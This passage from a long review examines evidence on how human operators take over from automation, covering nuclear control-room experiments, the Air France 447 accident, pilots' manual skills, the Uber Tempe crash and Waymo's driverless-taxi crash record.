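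Some evidence suggests that the kind of failure matters. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a 2021 experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took photographs with a simulated drone. One member of each team was secretly a researcher playing an AI. When a display stopped showing location information, the two real participants worked around it by passing the information to each other. When the supposed AI misunderstood them, they mostly kept repeating the request, and many teams moved on without a photograph. Some thought the mistake must be their own, because the AI ought to know better. This is one laboratory study with newcomers to the task, but it suggests that a result about one kind of failure may not apply to another.

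Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed out that a failure is a departure from what somebody expected, so someone has to decide whose expectations count. The label "automation failure" directs investigators towards the technology and "human performance challenge" directs them towards the operator, and either label can let the organisation escape blame. She suggested giving one event several labels, which seems sensible for accident investigation but would make a controlled experiment harder to define. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would rather study what the interface conveys to the crew than sort failures.

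None of the commentators defended the way laboratories usually stage failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and sorted 93 failure events into the new categories. Only two studies used a systemic failure. Most had the automation enter an unexpected or hidden mode. This also counts against Skraaning and Jamieson's impression that researchers almost always stage a sudden, unexplained loss of function.

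Loft criticised his own field because experimenters usually scatter a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, reliability depended on circumstances, and experienced people learned to predict when they would have to step in. This could be one reason why experts might escape the lumberjack effect in their own work but still show it in a laboratory, where they can't use their knowledge of when machines fail.

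### When is a null result evidence of no effect?

Much of the dispute is about how to interpret a non-significant result. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish between an absent effect and one the study was too small to find. Loft therefore recommended Bayesian statistics, both for new studies and for the existing studies with experts.

The usual tool is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Suppose one hypothesis is that automation makes no difference to takeovers and the other is that it slows them. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no difference means that the results were ten times as probable under that hypothesis. A factor near 1 means that the study barely distinguishes between the two, so neither side could use it as evidence. With eight crews, that result would not be surprising.

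Skraaning and Jamieson worry that a Bayesian answer depends on the analyst's subjective prior beliefs. They have a point, because someone has to specify how large a slowing the second hypothesis predicts, and predicting an enormous one makes the analysis more likely to favor "no difference". But a power calculation needs a similar assumption, and Bayesian analysts can report how the answer changes under several assumptions. The meta-analysis can't provide the effect size because it used rankings. The air traffic experiment's effect of half a standard deviation is a more useful starting point, although it comes from students.

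The two sides also disagree about whether the lumberjack effect is meant to be universal. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, so they count a failure to find it in realistic work heavily against it. Endsley treats it as a tendency that competing tasks, good displays and training can strengthen or weaken. She also notes that some of the other null results with non-student participants were in the predicted direction. One of these studies, by Calhoun and colleagues, had only six participants and a p-value of .16.

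Endsley's reading is closer to what an average across experiments can support. But if the effect depends on the absence of good displays, training and experience, it may be weakest in workplaces that have all three. A control-room designer would therefore need to know the conditions under which the effect occurs as well as the general tendency. Endsley cited accident records as proof that the problem reaches experienced professionals. The records show that it can, but not that it happens more often or does more harm at a higher degree of automation, because they leave out the crews who coped.

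### Other studies of control-room work

The 2018 slides describe another Halden experiment, from 2009, in which automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, with operators helping when something failed. Researchers searched the performance data for unusually bad episodes and flagged 17 of 144 cases as ones where an operator had probably been out of the loop. After plant experts examined those 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study had no comparison condition with less automation, so it can show whether operators' performance collapsed under high automation, but not whether they would have done better with less.

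Evidence from rail signalling points in a similar direction. Balfe reports in *Impact of Automation* that workload fell as automation increased, during normal and disrupted running. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. However, a disruption to the trains is not a failure of the automation, so these results support the benefits of automation in complex work more than they test its drawbacks.

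More recent nuclear research has mostly addressed other questions. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025) also covers automated procedures but focuses on workload and trust. Skraaning and Jamieson said in 2024 that Halden researchers were running experiments on systemic failures, first to find out whether such failures cause operators trouble. Those experiments are relevant to the classification of failures, but they will be relevant to the lumberjack effect only if they also vary the degree of automation.

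Regulators have a practical interest in the answer. Xing and Hughes Green, who wrote about nuclear regulation for the special issue, shared the concern that simple laboratory experiments generally do not predict how people perform with automation in complex process control. The American regulator, the NRC, had already sponsored a project in 2012 to get a low-cost simulator and collect its own data on control-room performance.

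### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would keep the licensed crews and the full-scope simulator but change most of the rest of the design. It would compare at least three versions of the procedure system: one that only displays and checks the steps, one that also recommends actions, and one that carries out the steps itself. The scenarios would have to stay the same across versions. Jamieson and Skraaning learned this from a 1998 Halden study that built the degree of automation into the scenarios. When they tried to verify the experts' classification from records of what the automation had done, they found that almost any ranking was possible.

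Crews would first work through a long period without failures, so that the researchers can check that more automation helps. Each crew would then face a failure it had no reason to expect. For some crews, a plant component would fail and stop the procedure, as in the 2002 experiment. For others, the procedure system would mark an unfinished step as complete. Comparing the two groups would show whether the distinction between plant failures and automation failures matters, as Wickens and colleagues argued.

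Just before the failure, operators would answer a few questions about the state of the plant, such as whether a valve was open. These questions may alert a crew that something is coming, so half the crews should not be asked any. The main measure would be the time until the plant was safe, and both sides would agree beforehand on how long a delay would have to be to matter.

A single laboratory is unlikely to find enough licensed crews to compare the two versions. If each crew used only one version, researchers would need about 75 crews per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. If every crew used both versions, about 40 crews might be enough, but the second failure would not surprise them much. Plants that already train their operators in simulators could perhaps run the same scenario during training and pool the results.

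If the more automated crews took longer in both kinds of failure, Jamieson and Skraaning would have to give up their main objection. If those crews took longer only when the procedure system misled them, Wickens and colleagues would be right about why the earlier experiment found no effect. If the pooled results ruled out any delay that both sides had agreed would matter, control-room designers could reasonably stop treating the lumberjack effect as a reason to automate less.

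## Airline cockpits

The accident records that Endsley cited against the nuclear study come from aviation. Researchers often use airline crashes to illustrate the ironies in other fields. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) lists two airline crashes, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the 2008 financial crisis and a Tesla crash as cases in which people failed to cope when automation failed.

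### Twenty-six accidents and incidents

Endsley took her figures from a list of 26 events in Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*. She sorted them by what went wrong between the crew and the automation:

- 58% involved out-of-the-loop or awareness problems
- 36% involved difficulty directing the automation
- 27% involved confusion about what the automation was doing

The shares add up to more than 100% because some events had several problems. The 36% can't be exactly right, since nine of 26 events would be 35% and ten would be 38%.

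Most of the events on the list are old. Twenty-four happened between 1972 and 1996, and the list omits both the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Many entries come from *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), which the FAA, the American aviation regulator, produced after an Airbus crash at Nagoya killed 264 people. The FAA team was studying problems between crews and automation, so it chose events that illustrated them. Endsley's 58% is therefore a share of events already selected as automation problems, and it does not measure what share of all accidents involve lost awareness.

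A collection like this also can't show how often automation prevented an accident. Suppose airliners would have 40 accidents in ten million flights without autopilots and 15 with them, and 10 of those 15 involve the autopilot. Someone collecting automation accidents would find those 10 and might conclude that autopilots are dangerous, even though there were 25 fewer accidents overall. Gawron's list contains one event in which automation was part of both the problem and the recovery. In 1989, a Boeing 767 approaching Boston was descending too fast after the captain changed autopilot settings. An automatic ground-proximity warning and the control tower alerted the crew, who climbed away from about 500 feet.

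*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) drew on a broader set of American accident records, covering 1983 to 1999. Mechanical problems contributed to the total number of accidents to a statistically significant degree (p = .04), but automation problems did not. However, the analysis seems to have used only 16 data points, probably one per year, so it could easily have missed a contribution from automation. It also couldn't count prevented accidents.

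The FAA team found that pilots had lost track of the autopilot's mode (which of its functions was active) in only 6% of incident reports. Gawron notes that the team suspected this figure was too low, because pilots can't easily report something they weren't aware of.

### Air France flight 447

A single well-documented accident can at least show how a pilot's takeover from the autopilot goes wrong. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, reconstructs flight 447 from its recorders. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. It was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

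Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

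The copilot who was flying took the controls. The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, and he corrected this with large stick movements while also pulling the nose up. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings and began reading out warning messages. The colleague also noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked him several times to descend. The copilot who was flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

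Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up. About fifteen seconds later, all three airspeed displays were correct again, so the fault had lasted only about a minute. By then the aircraft was near 38,000 feet, had lost much of its speed and was about to fall.

The captain returned roughly a minute and a half after the disconnection. Soon the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning had stopped although the stall was getting worse. The system treated its measurements of the wing's angle as invalid whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped.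 The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

**Loss of awareness.** Wickens attributes poor takeovers to failing to notice a problem, failing to understand it, or deskilling. The crew of flight 447 noticed a problem immediately but never understood it. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or identified the stall.

Most of this confusion began after the takeover, though. The first disturbance in the speeds came about a second before the autopilot disconnected, so closer monitoring could hardly have revealed it. The copilots had been discussing turbulence, had turned to avoid bad weather two minutes earlier and showed no signs of drowsiness. BEA did think the slow pace of cruising flight made the disconnection more of a shock. Even so, the accident is better evidence that people can fail to make sense of a sudden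 emergency than that monitoring an autopilot had eroded the copilots' awareness.

Neither copilot had received in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is small. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at about 10,000 feet and with advance warning. Both had also done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it did not include the many warning messages they saw that night. The copilots had never properly learned to fly by hand at high altitude, so their case is closer to Bainbridge's fear about later generations of operators than to deskilling, in which people lose skills they once had.

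**Poor displays.** The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen instead listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot flying worry about going too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at times indicated that the nose should go up. No display showed the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The pilots also had separate sidesticks, so neither could easily see how the other was moving his.

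BEA looked at 17 events in similar conditions to judge how other crews might have reacted. Those crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many of those who heard a stall warning doubted it. Yet the events known before the accident had involved no significant departure from the flight path. Poor displays and training can explain much of the confusion, which other crews shared, but they don't fully explain why this pilot kept pulling up. BEA suggested several reasons, including stress, the flight director and fear of overspeed, without settling on one.

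### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

One accident can't show whether pilots in general are losing their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but never volunteered advice.

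The pilots first flew along a programmed route with different amounts of help. They did fairly well flying by hand, without an autopilot or flight director. On arrival, for example, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, which was not a significant difference. They had more trouble during a busy part of the flight, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. According to the results table, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, although the paper's text reverses the two conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying with all the aids off.

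The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this early in their careers, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misplaced the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. One pilot made none of the errors that Casner and colleagues recorded.

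Finally, the researchers switched off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and made three instruments go wrong:

| Failure | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Wrong heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
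| All airspeeds wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning | 15 |

The last failure resembles the one on flight 447. Fourteen of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, which the pilot flying the Airbus failed to do. But half of them then triggered the warning between four and 13 times before they solved the problem. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

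Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills survive long use of automation reasonably well, while navigation and diagnosis skills fade. This agrees with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of the thinking that goes with them. Casner's experiment is weaker evidence of fading because it tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation. Some of the thinking tasks may have been harder, or the pilots may never have been as good at them as they remembered. Studies of doctors have come closer to a before-and-after comparison.

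The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = .76). Casner and colleagues suggested that these pilots had stopped following the flight while the automation worked, and so had let their skills fade. With 16 pilots, it is just as plausible that some did worse because they were less attentive that day, whatever had happened to their skills.

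Automation doesn't always narrow pilots' attention. In a 1976 simulator study that Gawron describes, seven airline pilots spent 73% of their time looking at the flight director when flying an approach by hand. With the autopilot on, that share fell to 50%, and they looked at more of the other instruments. Pilots can look at an instrument without thinking about it, so the study is compatible with the mind-wandering result.

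If hand-flying skills fade more slowly than navigation and diagnosis, a pilot who occasionally lands without the autopilot, but keeps the flight director and the route computer on, may be practising the wrong skills. Casner and colleagues recommended more practice at navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on ordinary computers, and some flying without the flight director. Bainbridge's short spell of hands-on control would then have to include working out what the aircraft is doing and what should happen next. A test of hand-flying alone could also underestimate deskilling.

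### Automation failures as interface failures

In three entries on Gawron's list, Airbus A320 crews made almost the same mistake. They meant to descend at an angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was set to a rate of descent in feet per minute. At Gatwick in 1988 the aircraft nearly landed three miles short. At San Diego in 1990 the pilot entered 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the crew caught the error late. At Strasbourg in 1992 a crew apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and the aircraft crashed.

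In each case the autopilot carried out the setting it had received. Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that the interface is the thing to fix in such events, and also in many where the automation really does break down. He wants a display to tell the crew:

- what state the automation is in and what it is aiming for
- whether anything limits its ability to get there
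- whether it is approaching the edge of its operating range
- whether its data are valid
- whether its plan makes sense for the flight
- how to intervene

On flight 447, the crew had no clear message about invalid data and no direct display of how close the wings were to stalling.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed inappropriate feedback rather than simply too much automation. Endsley's own count gives this view some support. Of the 26 events, 61% involved complex automation logic that did not behave as expected or as the situation required, and 38% involved selecting the wrong mode or disengaging the system by accident. A pilot who misreads the mode has lost awareness, so the same accident can count as an out-of-the-loop problem or an interface problem depending on who classifies it.

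The choice of label matters because designers should automate less if the problem is the amount of automation, but if it is the interface, they can keep the automation and show the crew more. Wickens's talk describes a relevant experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues, though it involved air traffic control. Forty-eight people with experience of that work used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good recommendations, its advice sent one aircraft towards another. Performance dropped sharply at this first failure, but much less among the half who also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes. The side view raised their situation awareness too, but it supplied information that the ordinary radar screen showed poorly, so it might have helped people even without the aid.

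Better displays also have limits when the automation can act forcefully on its own. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues attribute the two crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS, a flight-control function meant to make the new aircraft handle like the previous model. Clearer information could have helped the crews recognise what was happening, but they would still have had to overpower or disconnect the system in time. Designers therefore have to consider how much a function can do on its own when its data are faulty, as well as what it shows the crew.

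### Flying with one pilot

The most important recent regulatory decision is how many pilots should be in the cockpit. Manufacturers and regulators have considered letting one pilot fly the cruise phase while the other rests, which Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). Single-pilot operations (SiPOs) would go further, with only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to assess the risks, and their findings appear in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025).

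EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This leaves the case for one pilot unproven, but it is not a finding that flying with one pilot would cause accidents. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, lists the main risks as workload, uncorrected errors, incapacitation, fatigue and security. It has an interest in keeping two pilots, but says it agrees with EASA's own assessment of these risks.

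Taking over carries its own risk, because a resting pilot may have to wake up and deal with an emergency that somebody else has been handling. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, examined how long grogginess lasts after waking, as well as fatigue and boredom in the pilot left at the controls. Flight 447 had two pilots at the controls throughout, yet in the time left after its captain returned, he could not work out what had happened.

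EASA has not ruled out smaller crews. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it first wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups. Most of these features would add automation, which the remaining pilot would have to supervise without a colleague to notice mistakes or failures.

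## Supervised cars and driverless taxis

Some cars steer and brake by themselves but depend on a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and correct their mistakes. Some taxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel to do this.

Engineers usually place the two designs on a scale of six levels defined by SAE International, a standards body. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the scale, which runs roughly as follows:

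| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or brief help | Drives |
| 1 | Controls speed or steering | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Controls speed and steering | Watches the road constantly and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | May do other things, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself within a set area and conditions | Nothing, inside those limits |
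| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and driverless taxis are Level 4. The levels describe the machine better than they describe the person's job. Companies testing Level 4 systems on public roads often use safety drivers, who have to watch the road just as the owner of a Level 2 car does.

### What drivers do with the freed attention

When a car takes over the driving, drivers can learn either more or less about the road, depending on what they do instead. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed experiments in simulators and on real roads. It compared driving by hand with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and with "highly automated driving", in which the car also steers.

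On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 when they drove manually, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. In twelve studies that gave drivers small tasks on a screen in the car, drivers with cruise control completed 12% more tasks than manual drivers, and drivers in highly automated cars completed 161% more. Steering probably explains most of the difference, because a person who steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every three seconds or so, which leaves little time for a screen.

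With either kind of automation, drivers who were motivated or instructed to look for objects around them could be more aware than manual drivers, but those who took up other tasks were less aware. Similarly, pilots in Johannsen and Rouse's study who used autopilot planned more in some emergencies and less in others.

De Winter and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing studies rather than pooling them, so there is no average effect. They also counted a quick response to a sudden event as a sign of awareness. Some of their evidence for the awareness link is therefore about takeovers.

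Outside an experiment, drivers decide for themselves what to do with their spare attention. In a 2023 survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported more complacency. Both could be true of the same driver, who might see more of the traffic on most trips and trust the car too much on a few. Endsley, who drove a Tesla for six months as the only participant in her own study, also reported greater awareness. These are all self-ratings, though, and Endsley understood the need to keep watching better than most people do.

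Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 email in which Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, admitted missing motorway exits under Autopilot because he was busy with emails and calls. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

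In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update with more alerts and checks. NHTSA opened an investigation into the update four months later. Like the lists of airline accidents, NHTSA's crash records don't include crashes that the automation prevented.

### How long a takeover takes

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies measured the time between a warning or critical event and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The paper cites an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which found an average of about three seconds, with results ranging from 1.1 to 15 seconds. A car travelling at 45 mph covers almost 200 feet in three seconds.

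Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the warning was a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a task they had to look at. Age made no consistent difference.

These takeover times are hard to interpret because they depend on how urgently drivers need to act, and a slow takeover can be a good one. In one experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average to take over, presumably because they saw no reason to hurry. Another review found that drivers with more time took longer but also took over better.

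The effect of practice is a problem here, as it was with the nuclear crews' repeated stuck valves. Real drivers seldom rehearse shortly before an emergency, so experiments with several takeovers may make people look faster than they would be on the road. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that the pooled figures are averages, while collisions involve the unusually slow drivers. The analysis also measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

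Researchers have not settled how much warning drivers need before taking over. According to one review, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another review suggested ten seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) still describes only qualitatively how takeover time, available time and outcome are related, as a starting point for working out what drivers need.

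Most takeover studies also give the driver a clear signal, but more warning time doesn't help if the car fails to detect that a warning is needed. In a simulator experiment by de Winter and Stanton, drivers responded quickly to obvious events such as a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but they often didn't react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly.

### The Tempe crash

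On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

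The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which was meant to reach Level 4. One operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. She had completed the same test route 73 times with the system driving.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
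| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside its path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back its braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had her eyes on the road |
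| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record, it often treated her as stationary. At other times it predicted that she would travel along the next lane like a vehicle or a bicycle. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from crossings.

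Uber also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It therefore had the system wait one second in an emergency, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The system didn't alert the operator when that second began. After it ended, the system would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision completely. By then it was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert a fifth of a second before impact.

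Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The operator had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system poorly when it seldom fails. We can't tell from one crash what she would have done in an ordinary car, but a person who is steering can't safely look away for anywhere near 26.5 seconds.

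The investigators gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, among other factors. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there a person had 1.9 seconds to begin braking as hard as possible. Someone driving an ordinary car would brake on seeing the woman, but a supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Waiting one second to find out would use up more than half of that time.

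### Blame without the means to check

Ganesh (2020) uses this crash and three others to argue that supervisors of self-driving cars have an impossible job. The software uses sensor readings to estimate statistically whether something is a pedestrian, a lorry or part of the sky. Supervisors can't inspect or correct those estimates, yet the developer expects them to step in when the estimates are wrong. Ganesh borrows Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position, because supervisors who fail to step in absorb the blame much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

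Bainbridge made a similar point about control-room computers, but Ganesh thinks machine learning makes the problem worse because a system's mistakes depend on its training data. For example, Ganesh cites research in which object-detection software was worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. A supervisor watching the road can't see that weakness until the car fails to respond.

The Tempe crash supports only part of the argument. To prevent the collision, the operator needed to see a woman in the road and brake, which did not require understanding the software. But even if she had been watching, she would not have known that the software kept changing its classification of the woman or that the car was going to hold back its braking. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement. A supervisor can override a car without understanding it, but often will not know in time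 that an override is needed.

Ganesh has a stronger case about blame. Arizona prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020 and did not charge Uber. The article wrongly describes the charge as a guilty verdict. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Still, the decision to charge her and not Uber contrasts sharply with the findings of the NTSB's investigators, who traced much of the danger to decisions Uber had made before she got into the car.

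Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with much the same division of work between car and person. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds. The Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and the software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. These changes gave the supervisor more support and made the car less dependent on her, but someone still had to watch the road.

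### Why some developers removed the driver

Google had already given up on supervised driving. In 2013 it let employees try a prototype that drove itself on motorways while they watched. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. In 2017 John Krafcik, who headed Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, said that such drivers had lost track of their surroundings and would find it hard to take over. The company chose to develop a car that would not need a person to take over.

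Making this decision means accepting the ironies as a description of what people do, without trying to solve them by keeping people more involved. The car then has to handle every emergency within its operating area, or at least stop safely.

Money and ambition mattered too. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on more than 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others involved in the technology. One interviewee, who had taken part in a driverless desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, explained the appeal of spending billions to make one car intelligent enough and then copying it at almost no cost. A taxi company that still has to pay a driver for every car would lose much of that saving. Developers also promised transport for people who can't drive, which a supervised car can't provide.

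### The crash record of driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
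| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The taxis had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers at the average rate. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common.

Waymo compiled these figures itself. It counted its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The human rates come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

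People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raised the human rate for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% of them go unreported. That estimate may not fit these cities, but without the adjustment the taxis would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo didn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

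Waymo has a stake in the result, although it publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. A bigger limitation is that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis also keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, since Americans average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

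Even with generous allowances for these problems, the difference is large. A car with nobody on board ready to take over can have far fewer crashes than the average driver. But the figures don't directly test the two designs, because they compare driverless taxis with ordinary driving rather than with the same taxis under supervision. Companies also remove the safety driver only once they think the car is good enough, so a simple comparison with Level 2 cars would partly measure the quality of the machine.

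### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

A driverless taxi avoids the worst kind of takeover, in which a distracted person has a second or two to save someone's life. A taxi on a city street can usually stop, so by Bainbridge's reasoning it is a much easier case than an aircraft in flight, although stopping in moving traffic can be dangerous.

Driverless cars still need people behind the scenes. When Tennant and Stilgoe were writing, Waymo's driverless cars near Phoenix relied on a large support staff. The pair cite David Mindell's argument that technology moves people elsewhere instead of replacing them, and an estimate that it takes 168 people to keep an "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Ganesh points to the low-paid workers who label images so that driving software can learn to recognise objects.

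The remote assistant has the job most like the old driver's. When a Waymo taxi meets something confusing, such as a blocked road, it can send a question to a person who looks through its cameras and gives advice, but the car still does the driving. One transport researcher whom Ganesh interviewed imagined crowd workers in Pakistan or elsewhere interpreting a scene whenever a car could not.

A remote assistant starts with less situation awareness than almost any driver, having seen nothing of the trip before the car needs help. The assistant also can't come in early to catch up, as Bainbridge's operators did, because any taxi might need help at any moment. This may not matter much if the car is waiting or moving slowly, because there is time to look around. Automation bias seems a more likely problem. An assistant who has to confirm the car's interpretation of a scene may agree too readily,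 especially if it is nearly always right. Endsley's conundrum would also apply to assistants, because as the cars improve, they should need help less often and in stranger situations, giving assistants less practice with the situations they need to judge.

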